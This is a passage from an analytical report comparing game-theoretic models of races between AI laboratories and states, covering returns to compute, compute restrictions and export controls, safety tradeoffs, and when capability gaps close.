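The logarithm comes from the growth of compute over time. A laboratory with half its rival's compute can wait until its own has doubled, which takes six months here, so at small shares every halving adds about six months of delay. At the racing share the delay is shorter, because the laboratory still makes progress while it waits. Other contests over arrival dates will also be close to the ratio form in compute if compute grows exponentially and reducing it causes delay in this way.

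The 0.42 exponent is close to some of the board-game exponents, but it isn't independent evidence for them. Gan points out that fitting κ to the assumed research share determines only κ multiplied by the prize's share of the industry's total value. He assumes a prize share of one half. With a share of one quarter, κ would have to be twice as high and the exponent would be 0.84.

A low exponent is reassuring only if safety takes a moderate part of a laboratory's compute. Here safety takes nearly all of the research compute, so the race can still be dangerous. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, equally matched states choose full safety if m is low, but begin to choose less when m reaches 2.2. A laboratory that went from 50 to 0.06 percent research would give up more than 99.8 percent of its research compute and arrive 51 months later. A rival that kept racing would then have odds of about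 46 to 1 in its favor, which corresponds to m = 3.8.

The probability of catastrophe also depends on how dangerous Gan assumes full-speed development to be. His figure of 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not estimated from data. If the figure is 25 percent instead, removing the reward for speed closes 69 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 91 percent in the main calibration.

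### Other models of an AI race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. A state's probability of winning is a logistic function of the capability gap between them, which combines compute, research progress and national income. Racing adds a fixed 0.15 to a state's capability and brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if that state wins. If one of two otherwise equal states races and the other pauses, the racing state wins 82 percent of the time with a noise scale of 0.1 and 68 percent with a noise scale of 0.2.

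In the preprint's formulas, as in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a more decisive race makes restraint harder. Suppose the states are equal and the loser of a safe race gets nothing. If the noise scale is 0.1, a mutual pause is stable when each state considers a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. For a state to pause while its rival races, it would have to consider a catastrophe at least 8.9 times as bad. If the noise scale is 0.2, which makes the race less decisive, these thresholds fall to 0.76 and 2.2.

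One of the two states always wins in the formula, so this noise affects only which one, although the preprint describes it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. The preprint also treats the capability gap as given, but the gap depends on the returns curve if both states keep adding compute. A constant compute ratio gives a constant gap under logarithmic returns but a widening gap under linear returns, which makes the two states' incentives diverge. With a noise scale of 0.1 and a very large gap, the leader would pause in any case, while the laggard would still race unless it considered a catastrophe more than 4.2 times as bad as winning is good. The preprint calls this combination "Subversion".

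Fudenberg and Koh ask how far two firms push a technology when each step might end the industry. In their example with logistic profit shares, a firm level with its rival stops only when the hazard exceeds the growth rate of the prize plus half the decisiveness parameter. With the values from one of their graphs, the upper limit on the technology level is 1.0 if profits don't depend on relative position, 3.5 if decisiveness is 1, and 4.7 if it is 2.

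That model does not include compute. Technology rises at a constant speed, so the gap between two firms is a difference in time, as in Gan's model. If each firm's compute also grew by a constant percentage until it stopped, its technology level would be proportional to the logarithm of its compute, and the profit shares would follow Tullock's formula.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), two countries each choose either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Their chances of being first depend on both choices. The countries tend to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks, and cooperation becomes more stable when the risks are larger. With only two strategies and no variable for effort, the model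 can show why both countries accelerate, but it can't show what a cap on chips would do unless someone adds a link from compute to the chance of being first.

The models that use an exponential formula apply it to performance, capability, technology or time. Each of these could easily be logarithmic in compute, so the models don't support linear returns to compute.

### Halving a rival's compute or removing a fixed amount

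A restriction can reduce compute by a proportion, as when a quota halves the number of chips a country may import, or by a fixed amount, as when a shipment is seized or a data centre is cancelled. Suppose two laboratories have equal compute and a restriction hits one of them. The table gives the unrestricted laboratory's chance of winning, assuming a local exponent of 1 at 100 units. At 100 units, removing 50 units is the same as halving.

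| Returns curve | 100 each, rival loses 50 | 1,000 each, rival halved | 10,000 each, rival halved | 1,000 each, rival loses 50 | 10,000 each, rival loses 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (λ = 1) | 62.2% | 99.3% | Over 99.99% | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Square root (λ = 0.5) | 64.2% | 86.4% | 99.7% | 54.0% | 51.3% |
| Logarithmic (λ = 0) | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 51.3% | 50.1% |
| Saturating (λ = −0.15) | 67.5% | 62.6% | 59.1% | 50.9% | 50.1% |

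Under logarithmic returns, a restriction keeps its effect only if it keeps removing the same percentage of a rival's compute. A ban that halves a rival's compute when both sides have 100 units has almost no effect once they have 10,000 if it still removes only 50 units. Under linear returns, losing 50 units matters equally at either scale, and losing half matters more as compute grows.

Restrictions often apply only to new purchases of compute. If a rival owns 100 units and would have bought another 100, halving its purchases leaves it with 150 units, while the unrestricted laboratory has 200. At r = 1, the unrestricted laboratory then wins 57 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent if the restriction had halved the rival's total compute.

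The same distinction affects agreements that limit both sides. Suppose the leader has 2,000 units and its rival 1,000. If both give up half, the leader's chance of winning stays at 67 percent under the ratio form with r = 1. Under the difference form with the earlier value of k, it falls from 99.9 to 97 percent. If both give up 500 units, the leader's chance rises to 75 percent under the ratio form and stays at 99.9 percent under the difference form. A common cap of 1,000 units or less makes the race even under any returns curve, which is one reason a leader might prefer a proportional cut to a cap.

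A restricted laboratory can also try to make up for the lost compute with better algorithms. Doubling its algorithmic efficiency fully offsets a halving of compute, whatever the shape of the returns curve, but only if the other laboratory doesn't get the same improvement.

### When a capability gap closes

A restriction may also slow the growth of a rival's compute, so that the two budgets move further apart every year. Fogelson and colleagues prove that whether the gap in capability also widens depends on the returns curve.

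Let one developer's effective compute grow by a factor G each year and the other's by a smaller factor g, with both factors above 1. The theorem says when

q(G^t·x₀) − q(g^t·x₀)

approaches zero as the number of years t increases. It always does if capability has a ceiling. If capability has no ceiling, the gap closes only if q(x) grows more slowly than ln ln x, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (This second part requires that the slope of q against ln ln x eventually moves in one direction only.) Fogelson and colleagues also show that a curve that closes the gap under exponential growth does so when compute grows only as a power of time.

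The double logarithm is the boundary because it grows just slowly enough that the gap between the two developers' double logarithms approaches a constant even as their budgets diverge. The logarithm of G^t·x₀ is t·ln G + ln x₀, so the ratio of the developers' logarithms approaches ln G/ln g. Taking logarithms again turns this ratio into a difference, which approaches ln(ln G/ln g). With budgets growing fourfold and twofold a year, this limit is ln 2, so if q(x)/s equaled ln ln x, the leader's odds would settle at 2 to 1.

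Ordinary logarithmic returns are well above this boundary, and the gap under them grows linearly over time. With the same two growth rates, the ratio of the leader's compute to its rival's doubles every year, which multiplies the leader's odds of winning by 2^r. At r = 0.55, if the two laboratories start level, the one whose compute grows faster has an 87 percent chance of winning after five years. The table compares this with a saturating curve that has the same local exponent at the start. The last column adds a threefold annual improvement in algorithms that both laboratories share. This improvement would not change the logarithmic column.

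| Years | Logarithmic | Saturating (λ = −0.15) | Saturating, with shared algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 87% | 71% | 60% |
| 10 | 98% | 70% | 54% |
| 20 | 99.95% | 60% | 50.4% |
| 30 | Over 99.99% | 54% | 50.0% |

Under the saturating curve, the leader's advantage grows to a peak of 71 percent after almost seven years, then slowly disappears. Fogelson and colleagues point out that every gap of this kind rises before it falls, and that convergence may take a long time. If the race ends within five or ten years, the height and timing of the peak matter more than the theorem's long-run result.

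Shared progress shortens the wait because it moves both laboratories towards the ceiling. The leader's chance then peaks at 61 percent, after about three years. The theorem doesn't apply if the rival's effective compute never grows. In that case, the leader's chance in this example would approach 97.5 percent instead of returning to 50. A country under strict export controls could therefore catch up on a saturating curve only if it could still get better chips or algorithms. For this reason, Fogelson and colleagues describe compute controls as a delay when the relevant capability is bounded, and as a way to keep a lasting lead when it isn't.

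For some dangerous capabilities, the important question is when a rival crosses a threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. The shape of the returns curve then doesn't affect how long a compute restriction delays the rival, because reaching the threshold takes a fixed amount of effective compute. If a rival's effective compute grows sixfold a year, cutting that compute in half delays the crossing by 4.6 months, and cutting it by 90 percent delays it by about 15 months.

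Fogelson and colleagues warn that their framework doesn't directly cover rewards that go only to the winner, such as a government contract for the best model. If luck played no part, the developer with more compute would win every such contract, even as the gap closed. They suggest using win rates or Elo when luck does matter.

The odds in the table return to even because the gap shrinks while the noise scale stays fixed. If the noise were a tenth as large, the leader would still win 82 percent of the time after 30 years under the saturating curve without shared progress. In the long run, cutting the noise tenfold delays the return to even odds by about 22 years without shared progress and about nine years with it.
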